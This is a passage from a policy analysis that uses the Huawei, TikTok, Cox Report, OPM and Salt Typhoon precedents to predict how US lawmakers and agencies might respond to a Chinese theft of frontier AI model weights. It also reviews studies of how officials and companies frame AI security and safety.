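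Joe Biden withdrew the first order in 2021 and kept negotiating over the second. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine presentations and 15 email exchanges with officials. Its last proposal, in August 2022, would have put American operations under a separate subsidiary whose key managers needed government approval. Oracle, an American software company, would have inspected the source code, and the government could have shut the app down in some circumstances. According to the D.C. Circuit, officials refused because some data on American users would still have flowed to China, they did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith, and they lacked the staff and access to check.

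Real incidents had fed that distrust. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to find out which colleagues were talking to journalists. The law firm Alston & Bird lists incidents that the appeals court later accepted as evidence, including that Americans' Social Security numbers were stored on servers in China and that staff there used data to track particular American citizens. Later that December Biden signed a ban on TikTok on government devices, but the Senate had approved it before ByteDance's admission. A broader bill in 2023, the RESTRICT Act, would have let the Commerce Department act against many kinds of foreign technology. It stalled after critics on the left and right objected to the powers it gave the executive.

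The bill that passed was narrower and moved much faster. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on March 5, 2024. Two days later the Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified briefing, then approved the bill 50 to 0. TikTok had meanwhile prompted its users to call Congress, and their calls jammed the phone lines in many offices. This seems to have persuaded some members that the app was as powerful as its critics claimed. The full House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 to 65.

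The Senate approved it on April 23 by 79 votes to 18, as part of a large package that included aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate vote is therefore weaker evidence of support for the TikTok measure than the House vote. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. After that, app stores and hosting companies could not lawfully distribute or support TikTok in the United States.

### What the Supreme Court accepted as evidence

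ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court based its ruling on the public record and did not refer to the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, because "secret evidence" in court raises constitutional problems.

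The public record held three main kinds of evidence: Chinese laws that require companies to help the state's intelligence work, the government's account of China's long effort to gather large sets of data on Americans, and material on what TikTok collects, including users' keystroke patterns and, if they allow it, their phone's contact list. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to get such information. The justices answered that courts must give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress." They thought it reasonable to infer that China might use ByteDance to obtain the data, even if it had never done so.

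The government also argued that Beijing could secretly change what Americans saw on the app. The public evidence for this was even weaker. The magazine Reason quotes the appeals court's statement that the government "lacks specific intelligence" of such manipulation in the United States. The appeals court accepted the argument anyway, citing what ByteDance had done in other countries. The Supreme Court avoided the argument, holding that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone.

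A publicized theft of weights would already have happened, so the government would start with stronger facts than it had against TikTok. An American AI company could still resist more effectively than TikTok did. The justices deferred to the government largely because a foreign adversary controlled the app, and they warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. They also noted that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. OpenAI or Anthropic would come to court as an American company and the victim of the theft.

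### A year without enforcement

Trump had turned against a ban during the 2024 campaign, and as president-elect he asked the Supreme Court for a delay. The Court's opinion did not specifically mention his request, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. TikTok stopped working for American users on the night of January 18 and came back the next day, "before many users even missed it," according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

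The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified progress toward a sale. Trump instead signed five orders between January and September 2025 that told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. His attorney general assured Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they would face no penalties for carrying the app. As the D.C. Circuit had described the law's enforcement, the attorney general can sue after an investigation. Congress had given nobody else that power, and no one else could easily compel the administration to act.

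In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data, content moderation and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law would count the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. It also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses. The law forbids any continuing cooperation on the algorithm, but Chinese officials had said the deal included a license for it. It is doubtful that such a license complies with the law, but the president decides whether a deal qualifies, and Trump had already declared that this one did.

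### Proof, audiences and lasting effects

The public evidence of spying was weak against Huawei and only somewhat stronger against TikTok. British inspectors found serious defects in Huawei's software, but the Internet Governance Project's *Let's Have an Honest Conversation About Huawei* (2019) notes that Britain's cyber security agency did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. The Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, concluded that Huawei was guilty at worst of bad engineering. That conclusion goes too far, because any intelligence service can enter a badly built network more easily, whatever the builder intended. Still, no government showed the public a case of Huawei spying through an American network. TikTok's critics could point to misuse of data, though mostly by a company trying to find the source of leaks.

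This record counts against the prediction that governments go further when they can show evidence. The Estonian case may be a poor guide here because Estonia had to persuade foreign governments. American officials could brief members of Congress in secret, and they didn't need Congress to impose export controls. They did need to persuade allies, and the thin public evidence on Huawei made this harder. After a theft of weights, publishing proof would probably matter more for getting other countries to restrict chip sales than for passing measures at home.

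The executive branch was the decisive audience in the Huawei case. Congress passed the purchasing ban and funded the removal of Huawei equipment, but Commerce Department officials wrote the chip rule that did the most damage. In the TikTok case, judges threw out the president's bans, and Congress then passed a harsher measure with large majorities. The theory's prediction that executive measures go furthest is therefore only half right, and the speed of the House vote counts against it. But the executive still had the final say over TikTok, because a president who disliked the law could leave it unenforced for a year.

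Ordinary citizens had little say in the Huawei measures. *Why the Sino-US technology relationship has changed*, Huang's master's thesis on speeches by Trump and Biden, treats a lack of public opposition as a sign that the public accepted the securitizing claim. But most Americans had probably never heard of the Entity List, and people can't accept or reject a policy they don't know about. TikTok's users knew about the law targeting the app and failed to stop it, but they may have helped to stop its enforcement, since Trump said he had a warm spot for the app and credited it with helping him among young voters.

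The Huawei measures have lasted. Biden kept the company on the Entity List, and in 2024 his Commerce Department canceled some of its remaining suppliers' licenses. In 2021 Congress voted to stop the FCC from approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment, by 420 to 4 in the House. The Commerce Department also used the 2019 emergency order to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and to restrict Chinese software in cars in 2025. Higgs would have expected this. Ding goes further and argues that securitization has become the normal way of handling China, though the theory describes it as an exception. In Ding's view, politicians benefit from toughness on China whether or not the policies work, so they respond to disappointing results by trying more of the same.

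Presidents did trade some measures away. Trump lifted the ZTE ban during trade talks, and TikTok's fate was part of his negotiations with Beijing throughout 2025. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is an even clearer example of a threat that faded. Trump issued an order against it on the same day as his first TikTok order, but a judge blocked the ban and Biden withdrew the order. The 2024 law did not name WeChat, and people in the United States still use it. Looking only at Huawei and TikTok would lead someone to overestimate how reliably accusations turn into policy.

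Neither case shows security measures displacing a general law. The US had no broad federal privacy statute when Congress took up TikTok. A House committee had approved one in 2022 by 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor, mainly because the parties and the states disagreed over whether it should override state privacy laws and let individuals sue. A new attempt collapsed over much the same disputes in June 2024, two months after the TikTok law passed. Congress did pass a narrow privacy measure alongside the TikTok law, which stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries but lets them keep selling it to almost anyone else. State privacy laws remained in force throughout.

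The Huawei laws dealt with equipment from particular suppliers and didn't require carriers to defend their networks against hackers. After Chinese hackers broke into several carriers, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a duty to do so. A new majority on the commission reversed the ruling that November.

At the state level, this pattern resembles adding security rules to existing protections. It is less reassuring in Congress, where lawmakers passed the part of a general protection that they could aim at a foreign adversary, while the general version failed for separate reasons. The same pattern in AI would produce a quick federal law on guarding weights against China and no federal law on testing models, with the California, New York and Illinois statutes still in force. It would be hard to blame the theft for the lack of a federal testing law, because Congress might never have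 passed one anyway.

### How far the analogy holds

The Huawei and TikTok cases concerned foreign products entering the American market, so most of the measures used in them would be useless after a theft of American model weights. Refusing to buy a foreign company's equipment, paying carriers to remove it, or ordering the sale of an app would not delete a file from computers in China. The Cox Report of 1999 is a closer precedent in this respect, because it dealt with China's acquisition of American weapons technology.

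The chip rule of 2020 is the exception. It also aimed to keep American technology from a Chinese organization, and it worked abroad because it covered factories in other countries. After a theft of weights, officials would have an obvious reason to use the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule to deny chips to any company that ran the stolen weights, and they could do so in weeks without Congress. But the effect might not last. In 2023, three years after the rule was supposed to cut Huawei off from advanced chips, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by a Chinese company. Chip controls would also hardly hinder an intelligence service that wanted the weights only for its own hacking.

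The burden would also fall on different people. The measures against Huawei and TikTok were aimed at foreign companies, and the Americans they hurt were rural carriers, video makers and some investors. After a theft, American AI developers would bear the burden of staff vetting, secrecy and limits on foreign customers. They could resist, since they have lobbyists, constitutional rights and far more money than the rural carriers had. But they might welcome some of the measures, particularly if the government paid for their security or kept Chinese competitors out of the market. Neither case helps much in predicting whether they would support or oppose the measures overall.

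Both cases also built up over years instead of following a single disclosure. Huawei's critics waited nearly six years for their first major law. There is little reason to expect the same delay after a theft, because much of that time passed before Washington gave up on engagement with China, which it has now done. The long build-up also gave officials time to draft remedies, collect evidence and learn from defeats in court. The drafters of the 2024 law knew why the 2020 orders had failed and could work from the government's rejected agreement with TikTok. A Congress that responded to a theft within weeks would have less of this experience, and its law might fare worse in court.

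ByteDance's admission about the journalists is the closest either history comes to a sudden disclosure, and it had no quick effect that can be distinguished from what was already under way. Congress was close to passing the device ban, and the law that forced a sale came sixteen months later. But the admission concerned a handful of reporters, and the theft of a frontier model would be a much bigger loss.

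## Case histories: spying scandals and what followed them

Since the Cold War, Americans have learned several times that a foreign state had stolen something important, and Washington's responses have varied widely. In 1998 and 1999, fears about China led Congress to change the rules for the whole satellite industry and reorganize the nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress did much less after hackers copied the government's personnel files in 2015 and broke into telephone networks in 2024, though those losses were arguably as serious.

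### Satellites on Chinese rockets

In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on Chinese rockets. The United States had too few commercial rockets, and an American launch cost two to four times as much as a Russian or Chinese one, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Chinese rockets failed with American-built satellites aboard in 1992, 1995 and 1996.

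After the 1996 explosion, insurers wanted outsiders to confirm China's explanation for it. Loral, which had built the lost satellite, led a review committee that included its competitor Hughes. The committee met in Palo Alto and Beijing, and its secretary faxed the report to the Chinese before Loral consulted the State Department. Such advice is sensitive because China's space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their design. Loral told the government about the lapse that spring, and the Customs Service opened an investigation.

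The matter became a scandal only in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was criminally investigating both companies. The paper also reported that President Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China in February, during the investigation. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in the 1996 election cycle, and Republicans controlled Congress.

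The House moved fast, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *China*. On May 20 it voted 414 to 7 to forbid Americans from helping to investigate Chinese launch failures, and 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. On June 18 it voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican.

The Senate's bill had no such restrictions. In September negotiators from the two chambers dropped the export ban but agreed to return satellite licensing to the State Department, which controls weapons exports. Clinton had moved that job in 1996 to the Commerce Department, which handles "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. The new law put commercial satellites back on the State Department's munitions list, and Clinton signed it on October 17, 1998, as part of the annual defense bill. The Cox Committee had not yet heard any testimony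 about stolen nuclear secrets, and the public would not see its report for another seven months.

Congress declared in *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* that business interests "must not be placed above" national security interests. It required exporters to pay for Defense Department monitors at foreign launches, and it required a State Department license for anyone who helped investigate a failed launch. It exempted launches by NATO members and other close allies from these requirements. But Johnston and his co-authors found that the State Department's regulations restricted allies as tightly as everyone else.

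The Stanford critics also complain that Congress transferred the satellites without hearings or floor debate. Their complaint is fair at most about the transfer itself, because committees held about twenty hearings on the wider allegations between April and September.

### What the Cox Report alleged

In October 1998 Donald Rumsfeld, who had led a commission on missile threats, alerted the committee to a possible problem at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee heard testimony about it on only two days. It unanimously approved a classified report on December 30, then argued with the White House for months over how much to publish. The 871-page public version came out on May 25, 1999.

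The Cox Committee's *Cox Report Overview* opens by claiming that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The committee listed seven warheads, including the W-88, the compact warhead on Trident submarine missiles. It said the stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own."

John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, called that phrase "a reach," according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. He also noted that, by the committee's own findings, American help might have made Chinese rockets more reliable but had not improved their range, payload or accuracy. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Spratt dismissed an early rumor that China had obtained American encryption technology from the wreck of Loral's satellite.

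The Stanford critics went further and pointed out that the only public evidence on the W-88 was a classified Chinese document that an agent had handed to the CIA, and that nobody had established who sponsored him. They doubted that China could field a new warhead from stolen designs without nuclear tests, which it had stopped in 1996. Their chapter on Chinese politics lists misquoted sources and factual errors in the report. Two of the critics had ties to Livermore, one of the accused laboratories, so they had an interest in the argument. But an official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had also concluded in 1998 that it could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from publications, scientific meetings or its own work.

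The government had known about the suspected W-88 theft since 1995. In February 1998 Clinton ordered the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, to rebuild its counterintelligence. Congress passed its own measures only after newspapers reported the suspected theft in early 1999. A theft can therefore prompt a low-profile executive response while it is still secret, and publicity can then prompt a much more visible one from Congress.

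### New controls at the laboratories

Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons complex. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves DOE Reorganization; Clinton Leaves Control With Energy Secretary* explains that the agency was to have substantial freedom to set its own safety, environmental and counterintelligence policies. Clinton disliked the plan but would not veto a defense bill that included a military pay raise. He signed it on October 5, 1999, then told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to run the new agency himself and obey existing environmental laws.

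This is the closest the affair came to displacement, because a spying scandal gave Congress a reason to loosen an outside department's hold over safety at nuclear sites, though the stated purpose was better security. The agency still exists, but it did not settle the argument over how to run the laboratories. Norman Augustine, who co-chaired a congressional panel on the subject, testified that the experiment in partial independence "has failed," according to the American Institute of Physics' *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014). A later National Academies panel found that the agency had since taken several steps to address the criticism.

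Joint safety work with China suffered sooner. Since 1995, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting under close supervision to discuss how to guard nuclear materials and verify arms control treaties. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, the Chinese side said that new technical work would have to wait, and it later canceled other activities. This fits the prediction that cooperation with a rival suffers before domestic safety rules do, although China did most of the canceling.

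The laboratories also began screening staff with polygraphs (lie detectors). The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces how the testing grew. It started in March 1999 with about 800 people in high-risk programs. In August the department proposed testing 3,000, and that fall Congress ordered it to test 13,000. Richardson said in December that 800 would be enough. Congress expanded the testing again the next year, and the department eventually estimated that the rules covered more than 20,000 people.

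In 2003 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to screen employees for spies, mainly because very few employees are spies. If 20 people in a workforce of 20,000 were spies and the test wrongly flagged one honest person in ten, it would cast suspicion on nearly 2,000 loyal employees and catch at most 20 spies. AI companies would have the same problem if Congress told them to screen everyone with access to model weights. The Energy Department stopped routine polygraph screening in October 2006 and cut the number of people covered to between 2,000 and 2,500.

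Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos, became the public face of the scandal. Richardson had him fired in March 1999, days after the press reported the suspected theft. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified material, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. They did not charge him with giving secrets to China. He spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement.

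The case collapsed on September 13, 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) describes that count as unlawful retention of national defense information. Judge James Parker apologized to Lee in court, as the American Physical Society's *Wen Ho Lee's Settlement* recounts. Parker said the executive branch had led him astray about the need to jail Lee before trial, though he did not think the 278 days Lee spent in jail were unjust for the offense he admitted. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks.

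The new controls stayed in place after the prosecution failed. Congress kept the nuclear agency and expanded the polygraph program the same year the government gave up on proving espionage. The satellite companies were not criminally charged. Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

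### What the satellite rules cost

The State Department took over satellite licensing on March 15, 1999 (State Department 1999). By the end of that year it could not process applications on a predictable schedule, according to the Stanford critics, and some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites. Universities that built research satellites had to register as munitions contractors. They also needed a license and an approved security plan before holding even preliminary scientific discussions with foreigners.

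American companies then lost a large part of the world market, but estimates of the loss differ. The Space Review reports that their average share fell from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent after it. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study in which the share was 63 percent in 1996–1998 and 41 percent in 2002–2005. (ITAR is the set of regulations that governs the munitions list.) A third study, reported in the *Los Angeles Times*' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, found that the share fell 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45 percent. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change these shares a lot.

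The figures also don't prove that the rules caused the decline. Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) quotes an industry representative who admitted that new technology and swings in demand "blur the picture." A strong dollar also helped European manufacturers. Separate sanctions over Chinese missile sales had banned satellite exports to China since September 2001, so Chinese buyers would have gone elsewhere even without the rules. The Space Review nonetheless counts the $1.5 billion to $3 billion in sales that Americans lost in China as a cost of the rules.

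The largest estimate comes from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the rules changed. In a statement published in Space Daily as *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, it claimed that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. The rules probably did real damage, since customers had other suppliers and good reason to avoid American delays, but nobody has convincingly shown how much of the decline they caused.

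By December 2000, some of the strongest supporters of the controls admitted that Congress might have gone too far, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2000). The rules still lasted another twelve years because Congress had written them into a statute, and no president could return satellites to the Commerce Department alone. In January 2013, Barack Obama signed a law that let his administration do so, according to Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013). The Commerce Department regained control of most commercial satellites in 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

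### Google, the personnel office and the phone companies

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, reportedly including source code for its login system. This is the nearest precedent for stolen weights, because an American software company reported the theft of valuable files. Lohn places it in a series of Chinese operations that began more than twenty years ago with attacks on defense contractors. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked Beijing for an explanation, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong. Congress passed no law in response. In 2012 a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate after business groups opposed it, even though its sponsors had made the standards voluntary.

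The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, disclosed a much larger theft in June and July 2015. Hackers had taken background investigation files on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The forms list relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect but expressed some professional admiration for the operation. US officials would gladly have stolen similar files from China, so they found it awkward to treat the theft as an outrage.

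The agency's director resigned in July, and the White House ordered agencies to fix basic security flaws within 30 days. The government created a new bureau for background checks and later moved the work to the Defense Department. In December 2015, after years of debate, Congress passed a law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks. The Obama administration never formally blamed Beijing. In September 2015 it reached an agreement with Xi Jinping against hacking for commercial gain, but the agreement did not clearly cover the theft of government files. Lohn remembers the optimism of that period and hears much less optimism now.

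Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers that entered American telephone networks. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the intrusions in the fall of 2024, and by December the White House had counted nine affected carriers. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, and listened to or read the communications of far fewer people, including some in both presidential campaigns. They also reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organizations and had targets in 80 countries.

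The Biden administration imposed sanctions on a Chinese company that it linked to the hackers. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that a 1994 law requiring carriers to make their networks accessible for lawful wiretaps also requires them to keep intruders out. It also proposed that carriers certify their security plans every year. Carriers objected. That November, the new Republican majority reversed the ruling by two votes to one, saying that the commission had misread the law and that carriers were already improving security voluntarily.

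In its first days in office, the Trump administration had also dismissed the members of a federal review board that was investigating the intrusions. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had shelved sanctions on China's main civilian spy agency to protect a trade truce.

### Why some responses were stronger

| | Satellites and warheads, 1998–99 | Google, 2010 | Personnel records, 2015 | Salt Typhoon, 2024 |
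|---|---|---|---|---|
| What China got | Rocket advice and some warhead data | Source code | Files on 21.5 million people | Call records and some conversations |
| Control of government | Republican Congress, Democratic president | Democrats | Republican Congress, Democratic president | Divided, then Republican from January 2025 |
| Americans accused | Two companies, the laboratories, Lee and Clinton | Nobody prominent | The personnel office | The carriers, for weak security |
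| Legal tool at hand | The munitions list | None obvious | Mostly rules for federal agencies | The 1994 wiretap law |
| Business resistance | Present, but it failed | Strong in 2012 | Little | Strong, and it succeeded |
| Lasting result | Satellite controls for 15 years and a new nuclear agency | No new law | New vetting arrangements | A security duty withdrawn after ten months |

Divided government alone does not explain the difference. A Republican Congress faced a Democratic president in both 1998 and 2015 and held angry hearings both times, but only the satellite affair led to heavy controls on private companies. Knowing clearly what was stolen isn't enough to produce such controls either. The government could count the stolen personnel files almost exactly, while experts still argued over what China had learned about the W-88.

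The satellite affair stands out mainly because of the Americans involved. Loral and Hughes were accused of helping China to make money, and Loral's donations seemed to connect the president to the offense, so restricting the companies looked like a fair response. The phone companies were victims, though their weak security had left them exposed, and they could present new rules as further harm.

After a theft of weights, an AI developer would probably resemble the phone companies more than Loral, and it might defeat binding security rules as they did. That could change if a trusted employee had sold the weights, or if the company had ignored warnings in order to release a product sooner. A Democratic Congress in 2027 would also have a motive to connect the theft to a Republican president, for example by citing his decision to allow more chip sales to China.

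Having a legal tool available seems to help, since Congress could impose the satellite controls just by moving products from one list to another. The remedy was also familiar, because the State Department had licensed satellites until 1996. This supports Kingdon's view that advocates attach old proposals to new problems. But the FCC also had a legal tool and lost it within the year. The difference was partly that Congress had imposed the satellite controls, whereas a new majority at an agency like the FCC can reverse its predecessor's work in one vote. Lohn offers the counterexample of the Transportation Security Administration, which has upheld its cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railroads under both Biden and Trump. Those directives followed a 2021 ransomware attack that shut a major fuel pipeline and left drivers waiting in line for gas, whereas few telephone customers noticed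 Salt Typhoon.

Washington was far more hostile to China in 2025 than in 1998, yet it responded more weakly to the phone intrusions than to the rocket advice. The change in attitudes toward China seemed to matter a great deal in the Huawei case, but hostility may make it easier to restrict a Chinese company without making it much easier to impose costs on an American one.

Four cases with at least five possible explanations are too few to establish a rule. The one strong response, in 1998, came when almost every favorable condition was present: accused companies, a familiar remedy, a weapons secret and a president whom Congress was about to impeach. It also combined two scandals, one of which involved advice from American companies and no proven theft. The weak cases can show that a condition was not enough by itself, but not which of the 1998 conditions were necessary.

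## Studies of how officials and companies talk about AI

Officials and companies would already have habits of talking about AI when a theft became public. Several researchers have measured those habits in laws, official reports, hearings and company submissions. Their studies can show which arguments are available and who uses them, but not that an argument caused a policy, because officials often choose a policy first and find the words for it afterward. The studies also can't show what people would say after a theft that has not happened yet.

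### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labeled passages using 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "militarization," then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

The researchers compared language about threats with language about risks. Threat-based texts name an enemy and call for urgent action, while risk-based texts often have no enemy and call for monitoring and regulation. The counts suggest that the two do differ, since "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once.

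The contrast is clearest between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order.

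But a commission on national security would naturally write about the military. The highest "militarization" figure, 43.7 percent, is for a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which informs Congress rather than campaigning for policies. The code therefore seems to measure a document's subject at least as much as how alarmist its language is. The sample also can't show how common security language is, because the researchers picked government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

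Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions. Defense and security bodies tend to describe threats, while civilian departments tend to describe risks. They also considered whether party explained it, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They left that question open, partly because a 2020 Trump order on federal agencies' use of AI did not fit the pattern. If institutions matter most, the public's first impression of a theft could depend on whether the FBI or a civilian standards agency explained it.

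However, officials' language does not determine which legal tools they use. Biden's order had little military language, yet it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though no spying scandal had prompted him to.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that a measure aimed at a rival can protect everyone, and they give the protection of model weights as one example. If Washington required companies to protect their weights from China, the weights would also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. They compare this to the American decision to give up biological weapons, which they say was meant to keep such weapons from adversaries but lowered the danger for the whole world.

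This is a good argument for adding security rules to safety rules, but it is limited because better security does not prevent harm that a model causes while its owner is running it. The researchers themselves warn that treating AI as a national contest can lead governments to militarize it, spend more on the race and take less care.

### Security and safety in the same laws

Congress was writing about AI mainly as a defense matter well before the events of 2025 and 2026. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 147 AI-related documents in laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. All but 36 came from annual defense authorization acts. Each document is either a whole law or a section about AI within a longer one, so a single defense act can add dozens to the count. Still, the satellite controls of 1998 and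 the 2018 ban on buying Huawei equipment also passed in defense bills, and a response to stolen weights could easily take the same route.

In a second post on the same laws, the Emerging Technology Observatory ranked the risks that Congress addressed. Security came first, then reliability, then safety. Most provisions ordered studies, supported research or brought experts together, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Congress was therefore discussing AI in terms of security before it had passed many binding rules on it.

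Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) looked at how far safety and national security overlap in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They used software to compare passages from 91 policies, most of them American, with descriptions of five policy goals, and scored each policy from 0 to 100 on each goal. The 20 policies they had chosen as models of safety regulation averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security.

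Part of this overlap comes from the method, because Carvão and colleagues included cybersecurity in their descriptions of both goals. It is therefore weaker evidence that the two go together than it looks. The software also gives fairly high scores to subjects that a policy hardly touches. It gave the AI provisions of a defense authorization act 49.29 on antitrust, for example, so a score in the mid-fifties doesn't mean much by itself. The researchers add that their scores show whether a subject is present, not whether a provision requires, forbids or exempts anything. Their results weaken the case that lawmakers must choose between the two vocabularies, but they don't show which duties would remain in place after a theft.

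### What "safety" means in three capitals

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. It recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of one another and scored each pair. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

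In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.517), as it might be in laws on machinery or medical devices. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and in the Chinese texts it was closest to "stability" (0.242). In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), while "security" scored only 0.154. Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety mainly as an engineering quality, meaning how well a system works under stress.

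The two highest American scores are weak evidence because they may come from a single sentence. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 of the overlapping 15-word windows that the researchers examined, the number that a single mention would produce. The link to "security" is based on more text. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts record what governments intend, which may differ from what they enforce.

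American officials have separate words for safety and security, so they can drop one and keep the other. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so anyone judging by the name alone would overestimate how much safety work had ended.

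Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng warns that this could turn China inward and damage its AI industry. In the United States, companies play a larger part in presenting AI this way, and critics have accused them of doing so to avoid regulation.

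### The China threat as an argument against regulation

That accusation is common in the scholarly literature. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications that use the phrase "AI cold war," along with hand-selected policy documents. It traces the phrase to a 2018 article in *Wired*. Critics of the phrase say that it exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology companies resist regulation and win public money, and makes conflict and racism more likely. But the review also includes writers who think the people warning about China are sincere, and some who consider part of the danger real. A literature review can't establish which of these opinions about motives are correct.

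Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 into broad themes. The hearings included 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recordings. One theme was "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies build AI that serves the country's values and interests. Industry witnesses appealed to it in at least two ways. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead," which makes regulation a possible handicap. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects fake media, warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven approach," which makes strict regulation seem foreign.

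The hearings don't clearly support Leach's claim that senators then took up the industry's theme. Senator Chris Coons, one of the main examples, spoke about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons also asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy, which is not a request for less regulation. At that first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

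By 2025 the companies were asking for different things. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Much of the evidence comes from what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for ideas for a national AI plan:

- OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." It said state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
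- Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly in the name of national security.
- Amazon said that economic and national security were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets."

Politicians made similar arguments. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations." In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. He also said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their militaries and spy agencies. Vance did not present theft as a reason to deregulate, but a president could combine his two points to make that case after a theft.

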